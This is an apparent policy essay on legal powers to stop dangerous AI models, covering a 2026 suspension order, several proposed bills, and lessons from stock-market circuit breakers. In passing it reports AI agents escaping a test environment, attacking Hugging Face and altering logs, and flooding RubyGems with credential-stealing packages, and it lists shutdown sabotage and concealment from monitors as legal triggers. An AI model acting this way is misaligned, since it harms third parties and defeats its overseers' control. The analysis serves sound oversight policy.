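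The full 18 days are harder to justify. Anthropic's experts met officials in the week after the order, yet the models stayed off for more than a week after that. Anthropic also pointed out that every company's safeguards have narrow weaknesses of this kind, and argued that withdrawing a model whenever someone found one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but a trigger that any determined tester could set off would produce constant false alarms.

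### A trade law applied to a chatbot

The government did not publish the order or say which law it relied on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, while the order to Anthropic covered all non-Americans worldwide.

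The law also may not cover the use of a model. Export controls govern transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stretched them to cover use alone. For example, when a customer in Paris asks Fable a question, the customer receives an answer, but the model stays on a server.

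*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) objects that the government stopped Fable in a hurry, using powers that Congress had designed for other purposes and giving the company no due process. The essay takes no position on whether stopping Fable was wise. Anthropic similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

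The order was a reaction to an observation, and it came much faster than most legislation could. But nobody outside the government could tell what level of danger had triggered it or what Anthropic had to do to end it. Just Security urged Commerce to publish both, and to say whether other companies' models had the same weakness. Although the government can use a secret standard to stop one model, doing so doesn't encourage other developers to fix theirs in advance.

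Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for an explanation. Two of them, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, introduced their own AI safety bills in July.

### Four proposals

Lieu's bill, the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to shut the system down, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a "covered incident", which means any of four events:

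- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- A model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

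A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill is in a House committee. By October 19 it had 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, according to PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*. In August, Lieu called on Congress to pass it before the end of the year.

Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it privately in Congress until Politico published the text on October 16. The bill would give the government a much narrower power, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have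 to ask a federal court for the order.

This trigger seems narrower than the one Anthropic proposed in June. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company then wanted governments to be able to block models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". After criticism from safety groups, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state laws. No member of Congress had introduced the bill when it leaked.

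California's plan is broader and less precise. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts how the state could ensure that someone can shut down a dangerous model, and the state released the resulting recommendations on November 18. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors and order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency". The summary gives no number of deaths or amount of damage that would count as an emergency. The legislature would have to pass the plan into law, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations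 Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes giving the government power to block risky training. He would also have a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR found, it would grow by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8 during the wait, which gives a rough idea of how far ahead a rival who didn't wait could get.

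| | Signal | Level | Who decides | Response | Appeal | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Report of a way around safeguards | None published | Commerce Department | Suspend foreign nationals' access | – | When Commerce chose |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Deaths or damage, resistance to shutdown, concealment, loss of control | 10 deaths or $100 million; no minimum harm for the others | Secretary of Homeland Security | Anything from suspending accounts to full shutdown | To the Secretary within 48 hours, or to a federal appeals court within 60 days | No rule |
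| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk from a weapon, cyberattack or escaped model | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Federal court, at Commerce's request | Block release or use | Court decides before the model stops | – |
| California's plan | An emergency | No figure | The state | Immediate shutdown | – | – |
| Amodei's wait | A much stronger model | – | – | Delay in using it to build the next | – | After 60 to 90 days |

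In the first four rows, someone still has to decide whether to stop the model. The Kill Switch Act is the clearest example because its trigger is the most exact. Even if a model has killed 10 people, the Secretary "may order" the company to act but doesn't have to. The condition only limits when officials can act, whereas a stock exchange's circuit breaker halts trading automatically.

Amodei's wait comes closest to an automatic response. If a law defined "much stronger" in advance, for example by a score on a set of tests, the wait could begin and end without an official's decision. Because its length is fixed, it also avoids a problem with the Kill Switch Act, whose orders have no stated end.

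### Harm done and harm expected

To meet the death or damage threshold in the Kill Switch Act, a model must already have caused the harm, while the thresholds in Anthropic's draft cover harm that could soon happen. Under that draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge that a model was about to kill or badly injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Action under the draft might follow a test result, but it would still require a forecast of what the model would do. The company's experts could dispute that forecast for as long as the court allowed. Anthropic's version could prevent the harm if the court believed the forecast. The Kill Switch Act's casualty threshold requires no forecast, but it is met only after 10 people have died.

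A lower damage threshold gives officials less extra warning the faster the damage grows. Most US bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Kill Switch Act's threshold is $100 million, a tenth of that. If the total damage from an AI-driven cyberattack doubled every day, it would grow from $100 million to $1 billion in about 3.3 days. If it doubled every month, the lower threshold would give officials more than three months of extra warning.

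This objection applies only partly to Lieu's bill, because the other three kinds of incident don't require an injury. A model that interfered with an order to shut it down would qualify even if the shutdown eventually worked. Such incidents are closer to the near misses that make good triggers for government action when the harm would be permanent. They are also harder to define, because a developer and an official might disagree about whether a model had "concealed" an ability or merely not shown it.

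The 2026 report about Fable shows how much the wording matters. Nobody had died, and the model had not resisted its developers, so the Kill Switch Act would not have allowed the June order on the known facts. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to link a few minor software flaws to an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it seems unlikely to have succeeded.

The other is the break-in at Hugging Face. The attack and the altered logs fit Lieu's description of concealment or loss of control fairly well. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. It doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion still applied. The bill's text is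 dated July 13, a week before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Congress could close this gap by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

### How a government finds out

AI companies see most incidents first, so a government that has the power to stop a model depends on laws that require companies to report incidents. Reporting deadlines differ widely. The table applies each deadline to the Hugging Face attack, assuming that the incident qualified and the deadlines ran from July 20, when OpenAI found that its agents were responsible.

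| Rule | Deadline | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | August 4, or July 21 |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | 72 hours | July 23 |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | No fixed date |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | 15 days | August 4 |
| Anthropic's draft (proposed) | 72 hours, for outside evaluators who find an imminent risk | July 23 |

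California's deadlines come from an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Fifteen days is a long deadline for a bill about emergencies. Under Lieu's proposal, the Secretary might learn about an attack more than three weeks after it ended. A shorter deadline would help, but it would still be counted from when the company found out about the attack.

The definitions of a reportable incident are a bigger problem. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* and its companion recommendations for California examine the laws in detail. Three of SB 53's four categories of incident require physical harm. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, for example, the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows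 a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which a developer can rarely judge with confidence. An agent that escaped from a test and attacked another company would often fall outside all four.

The EU's definition has a different gap. It covers serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, the environment and property, but lawyers generally understand "property" to mean physical objects. The European Commission says that serious cybersecurity breaches also count, though its guidelines don't bind the courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU, but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials.

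LawAI proposes that California require reports of events that anyone can recognize, whether or not they do harm. Examples include the theft of a model's weights, a model getting around its developer's controls and an autonomous cyberattack. Companies would also report near misses. These reports would give officials a much earlier signal than a count of deaths. They would also include more false alarms, but an unimportant report wastes only some staff time, while an unnecessary shutdown could affect millions of users.

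Officials would need better reports as well as more of them. SB 53 requires incident reports to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved a model in internal use, and a "short and plain" description. The state can't use the law to demand a technical investigation. An official who had to decide within hours whether to shut down a model would have very little information. LawAI's proposal would let the state compel records and testimony and examine the systems involved.

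A stop power could also discourage companies from reporting incidents. If a report can lead to a shutdown, a company has a reason to interpret the definition of an incident narrowly or to avoid looking for incidents at all. LawAI would therefore require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. For Europe, it suggests following aviation, where people who report a safety problem can be protected from penalties. This protection would have to cover fines but not shutdowns, because reporting a dangerous model does not make it safe.

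### Abuse of a stop power

An official who can stop a model can also threaten to stop it for political reasons. Anthropic's dispute with the government in 2026 gives this worry some basis. Early in the year, the company refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered the company's products removed from its systems. One federal judge concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's decision under a different law. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider. According to Just Security, the dispute led some people to suspect that the June order was also aimed at the company.

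This history may explain why Anthropic wants a judge to decide before the government can stop a model. Under its draft bill, the court would consider every question "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that this makes a dangerous model very hard to stop. The court would have to weigh how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model running. The draft would also prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so California could not use the emergency power it is now considering.

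Under Lieu's bill, by contrast, the Secretary acts first. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the model stays off in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can then go to the same appeals court that upheld the Defense Department's decision. The Secretary must also send Congress a report on the incident and the order.

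One of the two bills risks stopping a model too late, and the other risks stopping one without good reason. In the example of damage that doubles every day, the damage would grow 128-fold if a court took a week to decide. An unjustified order under Lieu's bill could keep a company's main product off the market for weeks or months. A law could reduce both risks by letting an official stop a model at once and requiring a court to confirm the order within a few days.

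Leaving the power out of the law would not prevent abuse either, since the June order showed that officials can find a similar power elsewhere. Bullock argues that this is why Congress should write rules. A published list of incidents at least lets a company, a judge or a voter see when an order doesn't fit the list. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, doubts that lawmakers have got that far and warns that it is still dangerously unclear who would use the power, what they would shut down and when.

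Officials can also abuse a stop power by not using it. Because the Secretary "may" act, a company with friends in the government might escape an order that its rival would receive. An honest official could also hesitate if stopping a model would anger millions of voters. A rule that required at least a brief suspension after a covered incident would deal with both problems, but it would need a more precise definition of an incident than Lieu's bill has.

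### Services that depend on the model

Businesses build AI models into their software, and some of that software switches to the newest model automatically. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig warned companies that their sales systems or coding tools might be sending requests to Fable without their knowledge. If a hospital or an electricity company depends on a model, a sudden shutdown could do more harm than the fault that led to it.

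The June shutdown was a mild test of this danger. Fable had been public for only days, so few customers could have depended on it yet, and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. After a year on the market, Fable would have been much harder to withdraw. Stopping a model becomes more disruptive the longer officials wait, so early warning signs are more valuable because they are easier to act on.

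Lieu's bill addresses the problem by allowing actions short of a full shutdown. An order must be proportionate to the incident and could, for example, suspend only the accounts that are misusing a model. When Homeland Security writes the rules, it must consider lighter measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving users to a backup system or an earlier version. It must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure. With these options, officials could have restricted Fable's work on software security and left the rest of the model running, if Anthropic had been able to separate the two.

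A backup model helps only if customers can switch to it when they need it. Greenberg Traurig noted that customers who moved from Fable to another model might first have had to check the new model against their own security rules and contracts. Companies could test the switch in advance. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedures that the new proposals rely on. OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September, which is a good reason to test them.

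None of these measures would work on a model whose weights anyone can download. The government could order the developer to stop offering it, but copies would keep running on other people's computers. Officials would have to act before release, when the model cannot yet have caused any deaths and they have only test results and forecasts to go on.

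## Circuit breakers in financial markets

Most proposals for stopping an AI model leave the decision to an official. Since 1988, US stock exchanges have had a rule, called a market-wide circuit breaker, that automatically halts trading for a time when share prices fall past a set limit. The exchanges have rarely halted the whole market, but they pause trading in individual stocks much more often, which gives researchers more cases to study.

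### How a halt works

The exchanges measure the market by the S&P 500, an index of the shares of about 500 large American companies. Each day they compare it with its closing value on the previous trading day. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a US government guide for investors, gives three triggers:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
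| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

If the index closed at 6,000, the next day's triggers would be 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, so after a halt at 7 percent, trading continues unless the index is down 13 percent.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from trading firms, describes the process in detail. From 9:30 a.m., a data processor that serves all the exchanges receives a new index value every second. If the index is down 7 percent, the processor sends a message, and each exchange orders a halt in the shares it lists. In March 2020 this stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities. Options exchanges must halt too, and they stopped trading in about 900,000 kinds of contract.

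Traders can still place and cancel many orders during the halt. After 15 minutes, each exchange holds an auction in the shares listed on it, matching the waiting buy and sell orders at a single price. Other exchanges resume trading a share only after its home exchange has reopened it.

In 2020, CME, which runs the main market in stock index futures (contracts whose value follows an index), still halted trading by hand. It did not receive the processor's messages, so its staff joined a conference call with the other exchanges and halted futures when they heard that the trigger had been reached. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

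Individual stocks have a separate rule called limit up-limit down (LULD). The exchanges set a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5 percent either way for many large companies and wider for some other stocks. The LULD Plan's website gives the example of a $25 stock that can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If sellers' best offer falls to $23.75 and those orders do not clear within 15 seconds, the stock's home exchange pauses trading for five minutes, and it can extend the pause by another five.

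### Where to set the limit

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6 percent. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady concluded that orders had overwhelmed the markets and in effect halted them, even though no halt was planned. The task force preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

The planned halts were supposed to give traders time. When the exchanges adopted them in 1988, they hoped for "increased information flows and enhanced opportunity to assess information" (quoted in IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers*). Traders could also use a halt to find buyers for the shares others were trying to sell. Brokers could collect margin, the cash that customers who trade on credit must put up to cover their losses. Without that time, a customer who didn't pay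 could cause an otherwise sound broker to fail.

It took the exchanges several attempts to find the right limits:

| Rule | Triggers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow down 250 or 400 points (12% or 19% at the time) | Never reached |
| January 1997 | Dow down 350 or 550 points (about 4.5% or 7% by October) | Both reached on October 27, 1997 |
| 1998 | Dow down 10%, 20% or 30% | Not reached in the crash of May 6, 2010 |
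| 2012 | S&P 500 down 7%, 13% or 20% | First trigger reached on four days in March 2020 |

The first rules set their limits in points, so they unintentionally became stricter as the market rose. The Dow almost quadrupled between 1988 and October 1997, which made a fall of a given number of points a much smaller percentage. The exchanges had raised the limits in January 1997, but not by enough to offset this. On October 27 they halted trading for half an hour at 2:36 p.m. The Dow fell another 200 points within 24 minutes of reopening, which closed the market for the day.

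Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, considered this a false alarm. The Dow had fallen as far as the first trigger on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little evidence that the market was running out of buyers. They thought the halt might have added to the selling, because the second trigger was close to the first and traders knew that reaching it could shut them out until the next day.

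The exchanges then set much higher limits, which could miss a sharp fall. In May 2010 the Dow fell about 9 percent and recovered within minutes without reaching the 10 percent trigger. Switching from points to percentages kept the limits from becoming outdated, but the exchanges still had to guess which percentage meant danger. A fixed compute threshold for AI can become outdated like the limits in points, because it covers more and more models over time.

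### Stopping part of the market

The 2010 crash also produced the best-known example of a halt that seemed to work. A fund manager's computer program was selling a very large number of S&P 500 futures. According to the official report quoted in *The Flash Crash*, buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts by 2:45:28 p.m., less than 1 percent of that morning's level. At that moment, an automatic rule at CME paused futures trading for five seconds.

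The futures price then rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 in three minutes, a gain of nearly 4 percent, according to CME Group. The program was still selling, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that it continued until 2:51. The recovery therefore came from new buyers, whom a pause is meant to attract. Five seconds is too short for most people to read the news and decide to buy, so the buyers were probably other computer programs.

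The pause did not cover stocks, and many still had too few buyers. About 14 percent of securities fell by 10 percent or more, and some traded for as little as one cent. In June 2010, the SEC responded by approving automatic trading pauses for individual stocks, an early version of today's price bands.

These pauses caused trouble on August 24, 2015, mostly for exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade on an exchange like a share. Professional traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half of the funds' securities did not start trading on time on the New York Stock Exchange because of safeguards against a crash. Traders could no longer tell what many baskets were worth, and fund prices plunged.

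The exchanges paused trading 1,278 times that day, and 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 exchange-traded funds and similar products. One fund that held the S&P 500's shares in equal amounts traded below $50, although its holdings were never worth less than $71 per fund share, according to an analyst quoted in InvestmentNews' *Wild market volatility puts fresh focus on workings of ETFs*. The exchanges halted the fund 10 times, and for nearly an hour investors could trade it only in bursts of 15 to 30 seconds.

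The pauses were only part of the cause. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also had extreme price swings, although all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on schedule, and 80 percent of exchange-traded products had no halt. But August 2015 shows that a rule that makes sense for one share can do harm when it applies separately to hundreds of connected ones. The S&P 500 fell by less than 6 percent that day, so the market-wide rule, which would have stopped trading in all shares at once, never applied.

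### China's first week

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5 percent fall in an index of 300 large companies would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall would close the market for the day.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that the index reached both limits on January 4, the first day under the new rule. After trading resumed, it took only seven minutes to get from 5 to 7 percent. On January 7 the index reached both limits again, and the whole session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

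The limits were only two percentage points apart, even closer than the American ones in October 1997. In both countries, traders came back from a short halt knowing that another small fall would stop trading for the rest of the day. Anyone who might need cash before the next morning had a good reason to sell at once. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concluded that the halts failed to stabilize the market and made prices slower to adjust to news.

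China's experience doesn't show that every circuit breaker fails. Chinese share prices normally moved more than American ones, so a 5 percent fall was less unusual there and a weaker sign of an emergency. The American rule had wider limits, and its next test had a different result.

### Four halts in March 2020

As COVID-19 spread in March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 7 percent on four days in less than two weeks:

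| Date | 7% trigger reached | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On March 16 the index reached the trigger one second after the market opened, before most of its stocks had started trading. Trading still reopened smoothly on all four days, with every stock in the index trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. On the three days with early halts, about as many shares changed hands in the opening and reopening auctions combined as in a normal opening auction in January. The index never fell to the second trigger at 13 percent.

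The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market "without causing harm". Its main evidence was that prices fluctuated less from second to second after trading resumed. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found that selling pressure eased after the halts and that prices became more informative. Exchanges designed the halts and had an interest in showing that they worked, but they published figures that others can use to judge the halts.

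Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT and the lead author of the *Dark Side* research, doubted that the halts that month were needed. Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the trigger, according to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Prices were falling fast because a pandemic was closing much of the economy, and on this view the market was working as it should.

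The four halts were the most recent market-wide ones in the United States as of mid-2025, according to tastylive's *Stock market circuit breakers explained*.

### The magnet effect

Chen's doubts come partly from a theory that circuit breakers can cause the falls they are supposed to stop. If traders expect a halt at 7 percent and the market is down 6 percent, some will sell now because they fear they won't be able to later. Their selling pushes the market closer to the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

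*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) is an early formal model of circuit breakers. In the model, the possibility of a halt leads traders to trade earlier than they otherwise would, which can make prices more variable. In a version with a large market and a smaller "satellite" market that halt together, traders move from the large market to the small one, where prices then vary more.

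The later model by Chen and colleagues shows that the effect can occur without panic or trickery. In the model, two groups of investors disagree about how fast a company's dividends will grow. In normal trading, the share price is an average of what the two groups think a share is worth, weighted by their wealth. If the optimists value a share at $100, the pessimists value it at $80, and the optimists own 90 percent of the wealth, the price will be about $98.

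The optimists borrow money to buy extra shares. This is safe as long as they can sell quickly when bad news arrives, but they can't sell during a halt, and a large enough fall in the price could leave them unable to repay. So when the market is about to close, they want to sell every share they bought with borrowed money. Only the pessimists can buy those shares, and they won't pay more than $80, so the price has to fall to $80.

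The optimists anticipate this. As the price nears the trigger, they sell early, so the price falls faster and becomes more volatile, and a halt becomes more likely. The effect is strongest when the pessimists own little. If each group had half the wealth, the normal price would be about $90 and could fall only $10, instead of $18.

In the model, the market reaches a price limit more often once traders know about it. A regulator who wants a limit that the market will rarely reach will therefore set it too tight if they rely on past prices from a market without a circuit breaker, without allowing for this effect.

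The 2017 version starts from a market that already works well, so a halt has little to fix. The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), reaches the more balanced conclusion that circuit breakers can leave investors better or worse off overall. They do more harm when people trade mainly to share risk, and more good when irrational speculation drives trading.

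The researchers tested the theory on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports that as prices neared a trigger, volatility rose at an increasing rate, sharp falls became more likely and trading picked up. This fits the magnet effect. However, markets also tend to become more volatile when the news is very bad, even if no halt is near, and it is difficult to separate this effect from the magnet effect.

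The MWCB Working Group looked for evidence that the triggers draw prices toward them and found none at 7 or 13 percent. On March 11, 2020, the index fell 6.07 percent and then turned back. On the days with halts, it kept falling after trading resumed but stopped at various levels, which also suggests that the triggers were not drawing prices toward them. But there were too few cases to tell whether the 7 percent trigger made a difference. Between the introduction of the price bands and the report, the index fell by 6 percent on only five days, and on four of them it went on to reach 7 percent.

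### What would have happened without a halt

Exchanges halt trading only when something is already going wrong, so comparing days with halts to ordinary days would make any halt look harmful. Comparing the minutes before and after a halt can make it look more helpful than it was, because markets often calm by themselves after a sudden fall. Three of the four halts in March 2020 came within six minutes of the opening, and share prices are usually most volatile in the morning, so some of the calm that followed would probably have come without a halt.

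Researchers have had more success studying pauses in single shares because these are far more common. Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, studied all 1,513 automatic pauses on the Nasdaq exchange between June 2010 and June 2014 and compared each one with similar price movements in the same shares before the rule existed. They found that pauses tended to interrupt price trends and helped traders settle on a new price. Some traders were willing to buy while prices were falling, even before the pause, because they knew the rule would protect them.

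But the pauses did not calm the market. Prices were more volatile than in the earlier episodes, both before the pause and for up to half an hour after it, and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices was wider. The extra volatility before the pause looks like the magnet effect.

Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, reached a more favorable result in Tokyo. They studied the 500 most valuable listed firms from January 2014 to March 2021, using about 873,000 daily records, and concentrated on pauses at the morning opening. They relied on the fact that Tokyo sets its limits in yen and applies each limit to a range of share prices. A limit of 30 yen, for example, lets a 1,000-yen share move 3 percent before a pause but a 1,500-yen share only 2 percent. A share's price within that range has little to do with the company itself, so the rule pauses some shares and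 not others almost at random.

The pauses made prices less volatile afterward and narrowed the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices. Kasahara and Yamada found that this happened because traders placed orders against the direction of the price movement during a pause. On March 13, 2020, for instance, orders for Toyota's shares at 9:00 a.m. implied a price of 5,850 yen, too far below the last close for trading to begin. New orders arrived, the exchange widened the permitted range three times, and the shares opened at 9:09 at 5,926 yen.

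Part of the disagreement may come from the methods. Hautsch and Horvath compared two periods, and trading may have changed between them in ways they couldn't measure. Kasahara and Yamada avoided that problem, but they studied only shares that traded under the rule, so they would miss any harm it does to all of those shares alike. The pauses also differ, since an American pause normally lasts at least five minutes, while one in Tokyo ends as soon as the price is back within the permitted range, typically after three minutes.

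The way trading resumes also seems to affect volatility. *Nasdaq Trading Halts* (Christie, Corwin and Harris, 2002) studied halts that Nasdaq called because of company news. Volatility rose to more than nine times its normal level when trading resumed the same day after five minutes of price quotes, but rose much less when trading resumed the next day after 90 minutes of quotes. The overnight wait may explain some of this difference, because it gave traders longer to digest the news.

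The Tokyo pauses helped less when a volatile share was falling along with the whole market. Exchanges use market-wide halts in those conditions, so good results for single shares don't show that halting the whole market works equally well. The case for market-wide halts depends more on the alternative Brady described, in which an overwhelmed market stops anyway, with no plan for restarting it.

### A circuit breaker for AI

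Market halts work as smoothly as they do because of several features that AI developers and regulators mostly lack.

Exchanges use a public signal, the S&P 500. Anyone can work out how close it is to triggering a halt, and the company that calculates the index doesn't decide whether to halt trading. In AI training, OpenAI's detectors produce a signal at least as often, but only OpenAI sees it. Once a model is in use, the public may notice some of the harm it does, but reports to the government can take weeks.

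AI signals are also a poorer guide to danger. A falling index directly measures what worries exchanges, but Chen thinks price alone is not enough and that regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading. A compute total is an even weaker sign of danger. Making an AI signal public could also have a drawback, since the magnet effect depends on people knowing where the trigger is.

American exchanges can also halt all trading at once, because they follow the same rule and act on the same message even though no single company runs them all. The 2010 crash showed the weakness of halting only futures, and in Subrahmanyam's model, trading moves to wherever the rule affects it less. Similarly, when OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, its other models took up most of the computing power. No one can halt training at every AI developer, although each developer can halt all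 of its own.

A company can shut off a model that is already in use, as Anthropic did with Fable for all its customers in June. This works against a fault unique to that model, even if customers switch to a competitor, but it achieves much less when the danger is an ability that several companies' models share, such as finding security flaws.

Markets also have the advantage that their halts can be short. Fifteen minutes without trading does investors little harm if the alarm is false, and it gives buyers time to read the news and place orders. OpenAI's new rule gives staff a similarly short time, 30 minutes, to rule out a real danger. But OpenAI took weeks to find out why a model broke out of its test environment and to fix the cause. If training restarted automatically after 15 minutes, the model would probably break out again.

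Tokyo's pauses are a better example for AI training, because they end when a condition is met. An equivalent training pause would last until the model passes a stated test, with a deadline for someone to review the pause. For a model in use, a fixed halt of a few hours might be enough to check a report of danger, and most customers could wait that long. A longer suspension would need a separate decision, because it might hurt people who rely on the model.

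Finally, the industry rehearses market-wide halts four times a year. While preparing for a test in 2019, exchanges found they had different plans for reopening the day after a 20 percent fall. They agreed on a single plan in March 2020, the month of the four halts. According to the SEC, a 2022 revision of the New York Stock Exchange's rule requires the exchange to take part in all industry-wide tests and to join the other exchanges in sending the SEC an analysis after any halt.

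AI companies could copy this without agreeing on how dangerous their models are. A company could deliberately shut down a harmless training run and time how long that takes, to look for faults like the one in OpenAI's automatic shutdown before there is an emergency. For a model already in use, it could move some customers to a backup for an hour and check what breaks.

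## Automatic stabilizers in government budgets

Taxes and benefits respond to trouble gradually, unlike a market circuit breaker. People owe less tax when they earn less, and many who lose their jobs can claim unemployment benefits. Economists call these rules automatic stabilizers because they support incomes in a downturn without a new law. McKay and Reis (2015), in *The role of automatic stabilizers in the U.S. business cycle*, cite an official estimate that stabilizers accounted for $386 billion of the $1,089 billion US budget deficit in 2012.

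### What happens to one household

Suppose a worker earns $5,000 a month and pays $1,000 of it in tax. The tax is progressive, so the worker pays 30 percent on the last $500 even though the average rate is 20 percent. If the employer cuts the worker's pay by $500, the tax bill falls by $150, which offsets 30 percent of the loss, and take-home pay falls by only $350.

Now suppose the worker loses the job and gets $2,000 a month in unemployment benefits. Earnings have fallen by $5,000, but the household has only $2,000 less to spend than before. Economists measure the protection as

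share absorbed = 1 − (fall in income after taxes and benefits ÷ fall in income before them)

which here is 1 − 2,000/5,000, or 60 percent. A self-employed worker with no right to benefits would get only the 20 percent that comes from paying no tax. So would an employee whose benefits had run out, which in most US states happens after 26 weeks.

The signal is a change in one person's job or pay, so nobody has to decide whether the country is in a recession. Payments to a worker who loses a job end when the worker finds a new one. False alarms are rare, because someone who loses a job in a boom needs the money too.

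### How much of a loss the stabilizers absorb

In 2000, Alan Auerbach and Daniel Feenberg estimated the stabilizing effect of US federal taxes. According to NBER's *Table 1*, they raised every income on a sample of tax returns by 1 percent and calculated the extra tax. For the years from 1962 to 1995, the extra tax was between 25 and 35 percent of the extra income. They left out state income taxes and unemployment benefits.

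*Automatic Stabilizers and Economic Crisis* (Dolls, Fuest and Peichl, 2010; journal version 2012) included both, along with social insurance contributions. The paper used computer models of the tax and benefit rules in place in the United States and 19 EU countries before the 2008 crisis. One experiment cut every household's income by 5 percent, and the other raised unemployment until total income fell by 5 percent.

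| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share absorbed when all incomes fall | 38% | 32% |
| Share absorbed when unemployment rises | 47% | 34% |
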